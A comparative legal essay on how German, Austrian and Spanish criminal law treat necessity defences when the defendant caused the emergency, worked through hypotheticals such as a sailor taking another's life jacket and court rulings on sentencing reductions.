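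Neumann's own proposal starts from how people hold each other responsible in everyday life. If Max says that he would have drowned, Lena's family can answer that he should have brought his jacket, and most people would think that fair. Neumann treats such rules of fair exchange as second-level rules, which determine what arguments the accused may use in his defence rather than describe the crime. On this view, forgetting the jacket affects whether Max may rely on his emergency at all, but it is not an extra crime added to the killing.

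This seems the best explanation of why prior fault matters, because it gives a reason we could offer Max himself. It is less convincing on how much prior fault matters, because carelessness comes in degrees, while a rule that bars an argument either applies or doesn't. Also, the state punishes Max, not Lena's family. It may be unfair of him to plead his emergency to them, but he was still terrified, and a court that sentences him as though he had been calm gets the facts wrong.

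### The objection from timing and disproportion

The most serious objection to the exception concerns the punishment and can be put in five steps.

1. A court may punish people only for blame that existed when they committed the offence, and only in proportion to it.
2. When Max took the jacket, he was under the same pressure as a shipwrecked man who had done nothing careless, and the law does not punish that man.
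3. The only relevant difference between them is what Max did earlier.
4. What he did earlier may have been merely negligent.
5. If the court gives Max the full punishment for an intentional killing, it therefore punishes him for more than he did.

The first premise has a firm basis in German law. Section 46 of the *Criminal Code* makes the offender's guilt the basis for fixing the penalty, and section 20 concerns a person's mental capacity "at the time of the commission of the offence". Neumann reports that one scholar called the requirement that guilt and act coincide a pillar of the guilt principle. Neumann also insists that lawyers cannot suspend this requirement merely because they want a particular result.

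The code's penalties show how large the gap is. Negligently causing a death carries a fine or up to five years in prison under section 222. Manslaughter under section 212, which is an intentional killing without the special features of murder, carries at least five years, the maximum for a negligent killing. If Max was only slightly careless, he might have expected a fine for a negligent killing, but a manslaughter conviction without any reduction would mean five years or more in prison.

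One way to avoid the timing problem would be to treat the earlier conduct as the crime itself. German lawyers have tried this with people who get drunk in order to commit a crime, under a doctrine called *actio libera in causa* (an act that was free in its origin). Neumann discusses whether the doctrine could also explain section 35. But Max was only careless. Leaving the jacket at home was at most a negligent killing of Lena, which again falls under section 222 and cannot support a conviction for manslaughter. Another possibility would be a separate offence of carelessly creating an emergency, similar to section 323a, which punishes getting drunk when an unlawful act follows. Neumann thinks section 323a has led to hopeless complications, so it is not an encouraging model.

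A better reply questions the second premise. The law does not say that the unlucky castaway is free of all blame. On both the usual account and Roxin's, he killed unlawfully and kept some blame, but the state chose not to punish it. If the state does punish Max, it does so for killing Lena. He killed her intentionally and was to some extent to blame when he did it, so the timing raises no problem. His carelessness is only the reason for withholding leniency.

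But this reply does not answer the second half of the objection. Max's blame for what he did in the water was small because he acted under pressure, and forgetting the jacket did not reduce that pressure. A sentence that ignores the pressure is still out of proportion to what he did.

### What the reduction is worth in years

German law responds to the disproportion by letting courts reduce the punishment under section 49(1). That provision replaces the range from which the court chooses a sentence, rather than taking off a fixed number of years.

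The reduced maximum is three quarters of the ordinary maximum. A minimum of ten or five years falls to two years, a minimum of three or two years to six months, and a minimum of one year to three months. Any other raised minimum falls to one month, the general minimum for imprisonment. Life imprisonment becomes a fixed term of at least three years.

Section 212 sets no upper limit for ordinary manslaughter, so the general limit of 15 years for fixed terms in section 38(2) applies. The reduced maximum is three quarters of that, or 11 years and 3 months, and the five-year minimum falls to two years. For murder, the life sentence becomes a term of three to 15 years, with the upper limit again set by section 38(2). The three-quarters rule does not apply to murder because a life sentence has no maximum number of years to multiply.

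| Offence | Ordinary range | Range after reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Murder (section 211) | Life | 3 to 15 years |
| Manslaughter (section 212) | 5 to 15 years | 2 years to 11 years 3 months |
| Less serious manslaughter (section 213) | 1 to 10 years | 3 months to 7 years 6 months |
| Intentionally blinding someone (section 226(2)) | 3 to 15 years | 6 months to 11 years 3 months |
| Dangerous bodily harm (section 224) | 6 months to 10 years | 1 month to 7 years 6 months |

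Manslaughter also has an especially serious form that carries life imprisonment, and the reduction turns this into 3 to 15 years as well.

These ranges are still current, although the definition of murder may soon change. *Drucksache 345/26* (2026), a resolution of the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, notes that lawyers and politicians have debated a comprehensive reform of the homicide offences for decades without carrying it out. Rath (2026), in *Tötung von Frauen*, reported on 22 November 2026 that the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, wanted to add two criteria to the nine that currently make a killing murder, to cover killings of women out of patriarchal possessiveness. The government was still discussing the draft. The change would move some killings from the manslaughter row of the table to the murder row but would not affect the arithmetic.

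For Max, the lower minimum probably matters more than the lower maximum. Under section 56, a court can suspend a prison sentence of up to two years if there are special circumstances. He is certain to go to prison if the minimum is five years, but if it is two, the court could give him the lowest sentence and put him on probation. Section 49(1) alone doesn't make this possible for anyone convicted of murder, since it only reduces the minimum to three years.

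A court might also treat the killing as a less serious case under section 213, which would lower the minimum to one year even without section 49. But section 50 bars a judge from counting the same circumstance twice, so Max's fear of drowning could not both justify the milder range and reduce it further under section 49. To reach the lowest range in the table for manslaughter, the judge would need another reason for calling the case less serious.

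### No reduction for the firefighter

Withholding the reduction from people in a special legal relationship can lead to odd results. Suppose a tenant falls asleep while smoking and sets a block of flats on fire. On the burning staircase he pushes a neighbour aside to save himself, and the neighbour falls and is badly hurt. A firefighter who panics on the same staircase does the same to another neighbour. Assume that each has committed dangerous bodily harm and should have accepted the danger. Under section 35, the court may reduce the tenant's punishment even though he started the fire, but it may not reduce the firefighter's, even though she did nothing wrong before she panicked.

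Prior fault cannot explain this difference, since it would justify the opposite result. Hefendehl links the special duties to the division of labour in society, which puts some people in positions where they must often resist extraordinary pressure. If the law lowered a firefighter's sentence because of her fear, it would be giving her credit for the very thing that she, unlike the tenant, had undertaken to resist.

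Neumann considers a related explanation, that the reduction in wrong disappears when a person has a special duty to bear danger. The tenant's saving himself still has some value, which the court can weigh against the neighbour's injuries. The firefighter's own safety counts for less, because the public has entrusted her with the safety of the people on the staircase. This explains why the wrong she did is not reduced, but not why her blame isn't, since she may have been just as frightened as the tenant.

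Lugert notes that Roman law already dealt with special duties of this kind, for soldiers and slaves. Lugert also finds the modern provisions incomplete and not very consistent, because section 35 mentions people with these duties and section 34 does not. The strict sentencing rule seems defensible for a trained officer who abandons the public, but less so for a young recruit on a first call-out. Courts have some leeway, since a firefighter need not face near-certain death and a judge can still choose a sentence near the bottom of the ordinary range. For dangerous bodily harm the minimum is six months, which the court could suspend, and for manslaughter it is five years, unless the judge finds a less serious case.

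### How far the reduction answers the objection

The reduced range for manslaughter overlaps with the range for negligent killing between two and five years. A judge who thinks Max deserves about the same punishment as a seriously careless killer can therefore impose it. If his carelessness was trivial, the judge can hold that nobody could expect him to drown for it, and Max then keeps the full excuse. These two options deal with most of the disproportion.

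Some of it remains. There is a gap between the full excuse and two years in prison, and a person whose fault was slight but not trivial may fall into it unless section 213 helps. Max also has a conviction for an intentional killing, even if his sentence is one a negligent killer might receive. Some people will think the conviction is right because he killed Lena intentionally, though the unlucky castaway also killed intentionally and has no conviction.

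A greater weakness is that the judge may refuse the reduction, whereas section 35(2) requires the court to reduce the punishment of people who carelessly imagine an emergency. Suppose that Max's jacket is sound, but he panics, carelessly believes it has failed, and takes Lena's. He is entitled to the lower sentencing range. If he instead carelessly left his jacket at home and takes Lena's because he really is about to drown, the judge may deny him that range. This is hard to justify, because the person in real danger at least saved a life.

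One reason to leave the judge a choice is that people can also cause an emergency on purpose. If Max left his jacket behind because he planned to take Lena's and plead necessity, he deserves no leniency, and a mandatory reduction would reward the plan. But this argument supports discretion only when the prior fault was deliberate or very reckless. Some American codes draw that distinction by letting the degree of prior fault decide which offences a person can still be convicted of. German courts could come close to this without a change in the statute by normally reducing the penalty whenever the prior fault was merely negligent. Section 46 supports this because it ties the penalty to guilt, and an oversight on the jetty does not raise a terrified person's guilt to the ordinary level.

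## Danger to other people that the rescuer caused

Until now Max has taken the life jacket to save himself. Suppose instead that he goes sailing with Lena and his young daughter Mia and forgets to bring a jacket for Mia. The boat capsizes. Max can swim to the shore without a jacket but Mia can't, so he tears off Lena's jacket and puts it on Mia. Mia survives and Lena drowns. Max was as careless as before, but this time Mia, not Max, would have died if he had left Lena the jacket.

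### A relative whom the rescuer endangered

On the prevailing view, which Hefendehl shares, Max keeps the excuse even though he caused the danger. The wording of section 35 counts against this view, because the exception covers a person who caused the danger himself (*selbst*). So does the Bundestag committee's remark that only the conduct of the person pleading the excuse matters. In favor of the view, Max is under even more pressure than other parents would be, because he wants to put right his own mistake. It is also hard to see why Mia should suffer for that mistake, as she would if Max lost the excuse.

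The wording is less of an obstacle than it seems. Causing the danger is only an example of when a court may expect someone to accept that danger, and Hefendehl interprets the examples in light of the excuse's purpose.

The argument from pressure is too weak to support its conclusion. Max was also under extreme pressure when he himself was drowning, and he still lost the excuse. Guilt may well add to a father's fear, but it would be odd if a little extra pressure restored an excuse that the fear of death could not preserve. The argument also fails for a parent who endangered a child out of indifference and feels no particular guilt.

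Hefendehl points out that the argument about Mia also has a gap. People in Max's position act because they want to help, not because they hope to be excused. Max would have taken the jacket whether or not the law excused him, so Mia would have lived either way. Lena's family could add that Lena was no more to blame for the missing jacket than Mia was.

A better reason is that "accepting" a danger means something different when the danger is to someone else. If Max is drowning, he accepts the danger by bearing the consequences of his own carelessness, but if his daughter Mia is drowning, he can accept it only by letting her die. His failure to bring a jacket is a fair reason to reject his plea when he feared for his own life, but it is no reason for her to drown. The prevailing view therefore seems right where the rescuer was merely careless. It would be much harder to defend if Max had left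 the jacket behind on purpose, planning to use Lena's. A court could then rely on the statute's wording to deny him the excuse.

### A relative who caused the danger

Now suppose the passenger is Max's adult brother Tom, who left his jacket on the jetty because he thought it looked silly. Max takes Lena's jacket for him. If Tom had taken it himself, he would probably have lost the excuse, as Max did in the original case.

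Hefendehl cites the commentator Müssig for an argument against excusing Max here. On this view, Tom's life and health deserve less protection because he got himself into trouble, and this should count against anyone who harms others to save him. The argument has some merit, because otherwise Tom survives through an act of his brother's that could have sent Tom to prison if he had done it himself, and Lena dies because of Tom's vanity.

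Hefendehl would still excuse Max. The statute denies the excuse to someone who caused the danger himself, which Max did not do, and his brother's foolishness does not make it easier to watch him drown. The committee's remark also supports this reading.

This seems the better answer, because the excuse gives Tom no legal advantage. Max's act stays unlawful, so Lena may fight off both brothers. The only issue is whether Max deserves punishment, and he did nothing wrong before the boat capsized. If Tom shouted at Max to take the jacket, a court could consider whether Tom incited an unlawful killing, and his own carelessness would then count against him. The argument that Tom's interests deserve less protection would fit better under section 34, where courts compare the interests on each side.

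The two situations may overlap. If Max was the skipper and let Tom come aboard without a jacket, both brothers caused the danger. Under Hefendehl's approach, Max still keeps the excuse.

### Earlier fault under section 34

Section 34, on justifying necessity, has no rule on self-caused danger. *Der rechtfertigende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 1)* reports that German lawyers now agree that being at fault for an emergency does not rule out the justification. The court considers the fault only when it weighs the interests against each other. In 1885 the criminal law scholar Karl Binding still took the opposite view, writing that whoever goes into danger perishes in it.

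The lecture gives the example of a driver who foresees that she may cause a crash, accepts this, and does cause one. She then drives off to escape a beating, although leaving the scene of an accident is a crime. Courts in Cologne and Bavaria have accepted the justification of necessity in similar cases. But this driver had included both the danger and her later escape in her plan, so her interest in avoiding a beating no longer substantially outweighs the other party's interest in establishing who was responsible. If she had merely been inattentive, the balance could well have favoured her.

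Fault can also weigh against the person who suffers the harm. In a case the BGH decided in 1979, an unknown man had repeatedly entered a couple's home at night, until they stopped going out in the evening. One night the husband woke to find the man standing by the bed, chased him, and shot him in the buttock as he fled. The lecture treats the shot as proportionate partly because the intruder had caused the conflict.

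Earlier fault can also matter under the second sentence of section 34, which justifies an act only if it is an appropriate means of averting the danger. Universität Trier's *Rechtfertigender Notstand (§ 34 StGB)*, a teaching outline, lists culpably causing the emergency among the reasons an act may be inappropriate. It adds that some lawyers give this requirement no independent role. Roxin and Greco also doubt that it has one, because it is hard to imagine an act that protects a substantially weightier interest, all circumstances considered, and is still inappropriate.

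It seems better to consider the rescuer's earlier fault when weighing the interests than when judging whether the act was appropriate, because a slight oversight can then count for little and a deliberate scheme for a lot. If being to blame for the danger always made the act inappropriate, the effect would be the same as under Binding's rule, and it would hurt people who had done nothing wrong.

### The careless arsonist

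Suppose Paul burns hedge cuttings on a dry, windy afternoon. Sparks set fire to the house next door, where an elderly couple are asleep. Paul has no phone on him, and Mrs Sommer, who owns a third house, is away. He smashes one of her windows, climbs in and calls the fire brigade.

Paul has damaged property and trespassed. The broken window falls under section 904 of the *Civil Code*, which takes precedence over section 34 when someone damages an uninvolved person's property to escape a danger. Section 904 requires the harm he averts to be disproportionately greater than the damage he does. The trespass falls under section 34. Two lives were at stake, and Paul broke a window and intruded for an hour, so he easily meets both tests if there was no quicker or less harmful way to call for help.

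Paul's carelessness is a factor in weighing the interests, but it cannot decide the outcome, because the interests he protects are not his own. If it did, the break-in would be an unlawful attack on Mrs Sommer's property. A relative looking after the house could then lawfully throw Paul out before he reached the phone, and the couple might burn to death because of somebody else's mistake. The same argument applied to Mia, but it is much stronger here because taking away a justification lets other people stop the rescue, whereas taking away an excuse leaves it as unlawful as it was before.

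The result may change if only Paul's own shed is burning and nobody is in danger. A court might normally let him break a neighbour's cheap window to save an expensive shed. But Paul started the fire, so it seems fair for him to lose the shed rather than damage the neighbour's house.

Being at fault for the danger also does not lower the threshold. A driver who realises he is going the wrong way along a busy motorway may want to undo his mistake by turning round. According to *Der rechtfertigende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 1)*, section 34 does not cover the turn, because many people are in danger on both sides of the balance and neither side clearly outweighs the other. The driver's wish to repair his mistake adds no weight to his side. The lecture suggests that a different defence, for people whose legal duties conflict, might apply.

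### Punishing the earlier act instead

Even if the break-in is lawful, Paul can be punished for carelessly starting the fire. Some writers would also hold him responsible for harm he did during the rescue, because he started the fire that made it necessary. They call this *actio illicita in causa*, an act that was unlawful in its cause. On this view, the rescue itself stays lawful, but the court bases the conviction on the earlier conduct. The offence is intentional or negligent depending on how the person brought the emergency about.

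Suppose Paul lit the fire to get a pretext for smashing Mrs Sommer's window. On this theory he may still break in to phone, so the couple are no worse off, but he is guilty of intentionally damaging the window. Küper (1983) treated self-caused justifying necessity together with this doctrine in *Der "verschuldete" rechtfertigende Notstand*.

Most of the debate concerns people who provoke an attack and then defend themselves. Breuer (2008) surveys the debate and finds that the great majority of writers reject the doctrine. They mainly object that it makes the same defensive act both lawful, as self-defence, and unlawful, as the completion of a crime that began with the provocation. Bertel, who supports the doctrine, replies that one can disapprove of starting a conflict and still approve of a later act that resolves it.

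Other objections concern the earlier conduct. Under the doctrine, an insult would count as a killing if the insulted person attacked and died. A failed provocation would already be an attempted crime, and Roxin wonders how many attempted murders must then have gone unpunished. Some supporters argue that the provoker uses himself as a lawfully acting tool, but critics answer that the other person freely decided to attack. The doctrine also faces a constitutional objection, because article 103(2) of the *Basic Law* allows punishment only under an existing statute, and no statute contains the doctrine.

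The BGH has repeatedly rejected the doctrine, including in a 2000 judgment. But in that judgment it also treated defendants as guilty of negligent killing, although the fatal shot had been fired in self-defence, because the earlier unlawful conduct of one of them had created the danger of a deadly confrontation. Breuer regards this as, in effect, the negligent version of the doctrine, but doubts that the judges meant to break with their earlier rulings.

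Most of these objections lose their force when the emergency is a fire that the person started negligently. A fire, unlike a provoked attacker, makes no free decisions. Burning hedge cuttings in a high wind is already careless towards the neighbours, whereas an insult may be lawful. Negligent attempt is not a crime, so the problem of failed provocations does not arise. The court also needs no new doctrine if a statute already punishes negligently causing the harm in question.

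That last condition limits the approach. German law does not punish negligent damage to property or negligent trespass, so if Paul was merely careless, he would face no additional criminal punishment for the window. But suppose Mrs Sommer is at home, blocks the door, and breaks her wrist when Paul pushes past her to the phone. The push is probably lawful, since two lives substantially outweigh a broken wrist. Negligently injuring someone is a crime, however, and a court could ask whether Paul should have foreseen that his fire might lead to such an injury. If a court excuses Max for saving Mia, it could ask the same question about Lena's death. Max would be acquitted of the intentional killing in the water but might face up to five years in prison for setting out with too few jackets. This would answer much of the objection that the prevailing view lets careless parents off too lightly.

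### The man who held down his friend

The BGH has also considered what people owe to someone they have helped to put in danger. BGH (2023) (judgment of 2 August 2023, 5 StR 80/23) is the appeal in the case of the man who pressed another man to a kitchen floor. The defendant shared a room with the victim, his friend, in a Hamburg workers' flat. Two flatmates had beaten the friend badly during the night. The next afternoon one of them attacked him again in the kitchen, ordered him to wipe up his own blood, and told the defendant to kneel on him for a photograph or be beaten just as hard. The defendant, whom this flatmate had beaten before, knelt on his friend's back, knowing that the flatmate would use the scene as an occasion for more violence.

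The two attackers then beat the friend in the bathroom with a shower hose, a bicycle chain and a metal towel rail, and left him naked and unresponsive on a mattress. The defendant, who had gone out to buy alcohol, came back to a flat covered in blood, realised that his friend needed help, and did nothing. A man from a neighbouring lodging called emergency workers, who found the friend shortly after eleven that night. He would very probably have died without prompt treatment.

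The regional court had sentenced the defendant to ten months in prison for failing to help, an offence with a maximum sentence of one year. The BGH set aside both this conviction and the acquittal based on section 35, and ordered a new trial. It told the new court what to examine, but did not find him guilty of anything more serious.

On the excuse, the judges repeated that a person must look as well as they can for another reasonable way out, and that courts should apply this requirement more strictly the graver the harm the person is about to do. The regional court had considered only whether the defendant could have run away or moved out of reach. It should also have asked whether he had thought of appealing to the two other flatmates in the kitchen or threatening to call the police. He had all the more reason to do so because he knew the flatmate would go on mistreating his injured friend,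 which the judges thought put the friend's life in danger.

The principle is sensible, but the suggestion involving the two flatmates is weak, because one of them had taken part in the beating the night before and would do so again in the bathroom. The BGH acknowledged that some commentators criticise how much checking it demands, and a man who expects a beating within seconds can't check much. Threatening to call the police was more realistic, though it might have brought on the beating at once.

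The second part of the judgment concerns the hours after the events in the kitchen. Under section 13 of the *Criminal Code*, someone who fails to prevent a death can be guilty of a homicide offence only if they had a special legal duty to prevent it. One source of this duty is earlier conduct that created or helped to create the danger, which German lawyers call *Ingerenz*. The BGH requires that the earlier conduct objectively breached a duty and created a close danger of the harm. Conduct that encouraged someone else to attack is enough. The judges thought this might well apply to the defendant.

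They added that it would apply even if section 35 had excused him. The earlier conduct need not be blameworthy, and excused conduct is still unlawful. The new court therefore had to consider whether he had expected his friend to die without help and had accepted this. If so, he could be guilty of attempted homicide by omission, which would normally bring a much heavier sentence than ten months.

The defendant did not cause the threat against himself, so the case does not show when self-caused danger removes the excuse. But it implies that even if the law excuses Max for taking Lena's jacket to save Mia, he has unlawfully put Lena in danger and must try to rescue her. If he gets Mia to the shore, finds a boat there and knowingly leaves Lena to drown, he could be guilty of killing her by omission.

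### A duty to rescue but no licence to harm others

Hefendehl (2023), in *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt Teil 2*, reports that a minority of scholars, including Lampe and Schünemann, reject a special duty based on earlier conduct. Those who accept it disagree about whether lawful conduct can create one. FU Berlin's *Unterlassen Fall 2*, a teaching case, concerns a man who knocks an attacker into a pond in self-defence. He is a good swimmer and sees that the attacker can't swim, but he walks away. On one view, he had a special duty to pull the attacker out. The BGH requires the earlier conduct to have breached a duty, so under its approach he had only the general duty to assist that everyone has in an emergency.

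Paul has the special duty under the BGH's approach because he breached a duty when he lit his fire in the wind. If there is no better way to get help, he is both allowed and required to break Mrs Sommer's window. If he walks away, knowing that the couple will probably die and accepting this, he risks a conviction for killing them by omission, not just for negligence.

Küper (2019), in *Die Anwendung des rechtfertigenden Notstandes beim unechten Unterlassungsdelikt*, finds that German textbooks generally deny that such a strong duty gives the rescuer wider powers. A duty to act does not loosen the requirements of section 34 for actively harming someone. If the only available rescue fails those requirements, it stays forbidden, and the rescuer does not have to carry it out.

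Küper discusses an example of Roxin's in which a man on a sinking ship is responsible for another person's gold bars. He could save them only by throwing a passenger out of the crowded lifeboat, so he may let the gold sink. In an example of Frister's, a man is looking after a friend's Porsche when a hailstorm begins. He could shelter it in a neighbour's garage only by pushing the neighbour's Mercedes out into the hail, so he may leave the Porsche where it is. Scholars disagree about whether the duty to protect the property never arises or whether section 34 justifies failing to fulfil it, but the outcome is the same.

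Paul's fault is a reason to demand more of him, for example that he run a greater risk of burns than a passer-by would have to. It gives him no better claim on Mrs Sommer than a passer-by would have, since neither she nor the couple caused the fire. One could argue that he should be allowed to do more for the couple because he owes them more than a bystander does, but a stranger should not have to bear the burden of his duty.

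Suppose a lodger is climbing down the only ladder from the burning house, and Paul can reach the couple in time only by throwing the lodger off, which will kill him. Section 34 does not justify this, because two lives do not substantially outweigh one. Paul therefore has neither a duty nor a right to do it, and the lodger is allowed to kick him away. On the prevailing view, section 35 may still excuse Paul if the couple are his parents, even though he started the fire. He has no excuse if they are only neighbours.

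## The rule in Austria, Spain, Italy and other civil-law countries

Germany and Austria both introduced their present rules on excusing necessity on 1 January 1975, but Germany broadened the exception for self-caused danger while Austria narrowed it. Germany replaced its requirement of fault with the wider term "caused". Austrian judges had refused the excuse to anyone who should have foreseen the danger, but under the new code only people who knew about the danger lose the excuse. Spain excludes only people who intentionally provoked the emergency. Switzerland has no express rule on self-caused danger, and Italy, Portugal and France attach theirs mainly to a defence that they treat as a justification.

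### Knowing exposure in Austria

Section 10 of the Austrian criminal code (JUSLINE, *§ 10 StGB Entschuldigender Notstand*) excuses a person who commits an offence to avert a significant disadvantage that immediately threatens them or someone else. The harm they do must not be disproportionately more serious than the disadvantage. The court must also find that nobody attached to the values the law protects would have acted differently in the same position. Unlike section 35 of the German code, the Austrian excuse also covers threats to interests other than life, limb and liberty, and it allows a person to act for a stranger.

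The comparison with an imaginary law-abiding person limits this broad excuse. In March 1967, Austria's Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof, OGH) said that the test is what people in general ought to do, not what the individual is able to do (OGH 1967). OGH (1995) lists the requirements of the excuse, and in 2017 the court added that a defendant's own mental and physical state cannot satisfy them.

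Section 10(2) denies the excuse to a person who knowingly exposed themselves to the danger without a reason that the law recognises. This replaced a stricter rule, which the court had set out in its May 1967 ruling on Robert Jan Verbelen, a wartime Flemish collaborator (OGH 1967). Under the Verbelen formula, people were at fault if they had brought on the danger without a compelling cause and foresaw, or with due care could have foreseen, both the danger and the need to harm someone else's interests to escape it. The earlier conduct did not have to be a crime.

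The ruling of March 1967 used nearly the same formula but required only that the person could have foreseen the danger. Within two months, the court had given both answers that German writers still argue about. The court's database now refers readers of both rulings to the new wording of section 10(2), which mentions only the danger.

The change affects Max, who capsized without a life jacket and took Lena's. If he forgot his jacket and never noticed, he would have lost the excuse under the Verbelen formula, because he could have foreseen the danger with due care. Under section 10(2) he keeps the excuse, because he did not know what he was exposing himself to. If he saw on the jetty that he had no jacket and sailed anyway, he probably loses the excuse. That holds even if he sailed alone and took the jacket from a stranger he could not have expected to meet, since he need not have known about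 her.

The word "knowingly" leaves some doubt about how sure Max must have been. Sadoghi's short commentary, *Strafgesetzbuch StGB*, quotes the code's definition of acting *wissentlich*, which requires a person to regard a fact as certain. But section 10(2) uses a different word, *bewusst*, which Sadoghi also uses for conscious negligence, where a person thinks a result possible but does not want it. A danger is also only a possibility of harm. It should therefore be enough that Max realised he might drown.

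Under this rule, a sailor who checks and takes a chance loses the excuse, while one who never checks anything keeps it. The thoughtless sailor can still be charged with negligent killing for setting out without enough jackets, which weakens the objection that the rule favours thoughtless people. That charge describes what he did wrong better than a conviction for intentional killing would.

The condition about a recognised reason protects people such as Max and Lena when they go out with one jacket to rescue a family. The clause's wording also seems to help parents, because it covers people who exposed *themselves* to the danger and not a father who endangered only his daughter and then harmed someone to save her. German writers reach the same result for parents by arguing from the purpose of the excuse.

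The second sentence of section 10(2) also deals with negligence. It applies to a person who carelessly and wrongly believes that the conditions of the excuse are present, not to one who carelessly gets into danger. The court must then convict them of the negligent form of the offence, if there is one. Section 8, which Sadoghi also prints, has a parallel rule for people who carelessly imagine facts that would justify their act, and this supports reading both provisions as rules about mistakes.

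If Max carelessly believes that his working life jacket has failed and takes Lena's, he is guilty only of negligent killing in Austria. In Germany he is guilty of intentional killing, with a reduced sentence. The Austrian solution fits his fault better, but section 10 gives no reduction to someone who knowingly got into real danger.

### Couriers, deserters and escapers

Austrian judges have applied section 10(2) directly, mostly to people whose trouble began with a crime, while German judges have usually found some other reason to reject the excuse.

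In OGH (1978), a person who had committed offences voluntarily took part in more because someone threatened to report them to the authorities. The court refused the excuse for the later offences. In 1979 it also refused the excuse to a courier who continued a drug transport out of fear of the people behind the deal. In 1986 it connected this with the wording of the statute, reasoning that anyone who voluntarily takes up a criminal activity has exposed themselves to the emergency without a recognised reason.

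The statute also requires that the person knew of the danger, which the 1986 statement does not mention. An experienced smuggler no doubt knows that drug dealers threaten people, but a student carrying a first parcel for a friend might not. The court still referred to the Verbelen formula in 1979 and 1981, so foreseeability may have kept more influence than the new wording suggests.

The court took the same approach in 1987, in a case where the person allegedly threatening the defendant was a foreign undercover policeman posing as a drug buyer. If the allegation was true, the result is uncomfortable, because a drug dealer takes the risk of violent customers, but it is less clear that he should also bear the risk of intimidation by the state.

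In OGH (1976), the defendant deserted from the army to avoid arrest for an earlier offence. The court held that a person who intentionally commits an offence, and so creates the danger of prosecution, cannot commit another to escape the consequences. It applied the same rule to a smuggler who was trying to cover up a drug offence. In 1977 it added a different reason, that the threat of prosecution cannot create a case of necessity.

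The second reason is better. The first would leave the excuse available to an innocent suspect, who did nothing to bring on the prosecution. But the law can hardly let innocent suspects desert or smuggle whenever the police pursue them, because they have to defend themselves in court.

OGH (1977) held in one sentence that a person who exposed themselves to the danger by fleeing from prison has no excuse, but did not say what the danger was. The rule seems right for an escaper who steals a car because the police are close behind, but he has a much stronger claim if he falls into a frozen river and breaks into a hut to warm up. Section 10(2) might still count against him because he knew that running across country in winter was dangerous. Even so, breaking into the hut could be lawful as justifying necessity. Sadoghi notes that this defence is not in the Austrian code and that lawyers derive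 it from the legal order as a whole.

Some defendants lose for reasons other than earlier fault. In OGH (1990), a man had carried 400 grams of cocaine from Belgium into Germany. He said he owed money he could not pay, and that armed debt collectors would otherwise have come for it. The judges found no immediate threat and thought a law-abiding person in his position would have acted differently. They did not ask whether he had been at fault for the debt.

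The trial court still treated the pressure on him as a mitigating factor when it sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 150,000 schillings, and the Supreme Court left both penalties in place. Austrian judges can soften the result in this way even though section 10 has no special reduction, but they stay within the ordinary sentencing range when they do.

The threat must be immediate because, under any other kind of pressure, the law expects people not to save themselves at someone else's expense. OGH (1990) records this principle separately, from the same judgment, and the court referred to it again in 2017, when a defendant relied on threats several weeks old.

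The excuse fails for a similar reason when employees fear for their jobs. In OGH (1980), a man had followed the instructions of his employer, who was also his father. The court held that possible dismissal could not support the excuse. It later explained that a significant disadvantage must be imminent and weigh so heavily on the mind that the unlawful act can, as an exception, be excused. In 1989 it added that being a subordinate in a firm is not enough, and it was still citing the rule in 2018. The employee had not caused his own danger by taking the job, so his case falls under the general conditions of section 10, not section 10(2).

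### Intentional provocation in Spain

Article 20.5 of the Spanish Criminal Code, quoted in Lerman (2017), *Colisión de competencias en casos de estado de necesidad exculpante*, sets three conditions for necessity. The harm the person causes must not be greater than the harm they are trying to avoid, they must not have intentionally provoked the situation of necessity, and their job must not oblige them to sacrifice themselves.

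Carelessness is therefore not enough to lose the defence. The legislature evidently chose the wording of article 20.5 deliberately, because the same article sets a stricter rule for people who cause their own mental disturbance. Under that rule, reprinted in Tirant's *Dosier Legitima Defensa* (2024), a temporary mental disorder does not exempt people who brought it on in order to commit the offence, or when they foresaw or should have foreseen that they would commit it.

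It is less obvious what the person must have intended. Suppose Max ignores a storm warning because he enjoys rough water. He intends to sail, but not to capsize or to take anybody's jacket. The intention might have to cover only the sailing, or the emergency too, or even the later harm to Lena.

The first possibility would make "intentionally" almost meaningless, though some have supported it, thinking that any voluntary conduct that led to the emergency was enough. It also does not fit a Supreme Court judgment from the 1990s. A hunter had gone into a valley in northern Spain where he knew that bears were common and that hunting them was illegal. A bear came out of the trees straight towards him and he shot it. The judges granted him the full defence because, although he had entered the area voluntarily, he had not intentionally provoked the emergency.

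Most Spanish lawyers now hold that the defence is lost only if the person intended to cause the emergency itself. This fits the wording of article 20.5, which refers to provoking "the situation of necessity". The person need not have planned the later harm, because article 20.5, unlike article 20.1, does not expressly mention a purpose of committing the offence.

Navarro Castillo (2016), in the law degree thesis *Justificación y exculpación penal*, considers a man who tries to gas himself in a neighbour's home, changes his mind at the last moment, and smashes the door to get out. He created the danger on purpose but had no plan to damage the door. Navarro Castillo would give him a partial defence, but none to someone who starts a fire to kill another person and then claims that he had to choose between their lives.

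Some Spanish writers also treat people as having intentionally provoked an emergency if they seriously thought it possible and accepted it. Max could then lose the defence on the rescue trip with one jacket, because article 20.5 makes no exception for people who had a good reason. The best answer is probably that someone who goes to help in a storm has not provoked the emergency.

A partial defence softens the Spanish rule. Under articles 21.1 and 68, a court lowers the penalty by one or two grades when a non-essential condition of the defence is missing. For intentional homicide, which normally carries 10 to 15 years, one grade lower is five to ten years and two grades lower is two and a half to five. Delictum's *El estado de necesidad* (2017), a teaching note from the University of Navarra, says the partial defence is available to a person who provoked the emergency, but not to one whose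 job obliged them to bear it. German law likewise treats a tenant who carelessly caused the danger differently from a firefighter whose job is to face it.

### What happens to the careless in Spain

If Max was merely careless, he keeps the full Spanish defence for what he did in the water, and the court can convict him only for what he did on the jetty. Sánchez Dafauce (2019), in *Algunos problemas singulares de la antijuridicidad penal*, shows that convicting him on that basis is harder than it seems.

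In Sánchez Dafauce's example, a railway pointsman mistakenly lets a goods train run at full speed into a station where a passenger train is standing with one worker inside. The pointsman can prevent the collision only by diverting the goods train to another track, where he knows there is a second worker whom he cannot warn. He diverts it, and the second worker dies.

Many Spanish writers would call the diversion an intentional, unlawful killing and excuse it, because the harm done equals the harm avoided. The pointsman should then answer for his original mistake. But the mistake endangered only the man in the passenger train. The second worker was in danger only once the pointsman decided on the diversion, which was unlawful on this view. Treating the mistake as the negligent killing of the second worker assumes that people who make mistakes will commit forbidden acts to correct them.

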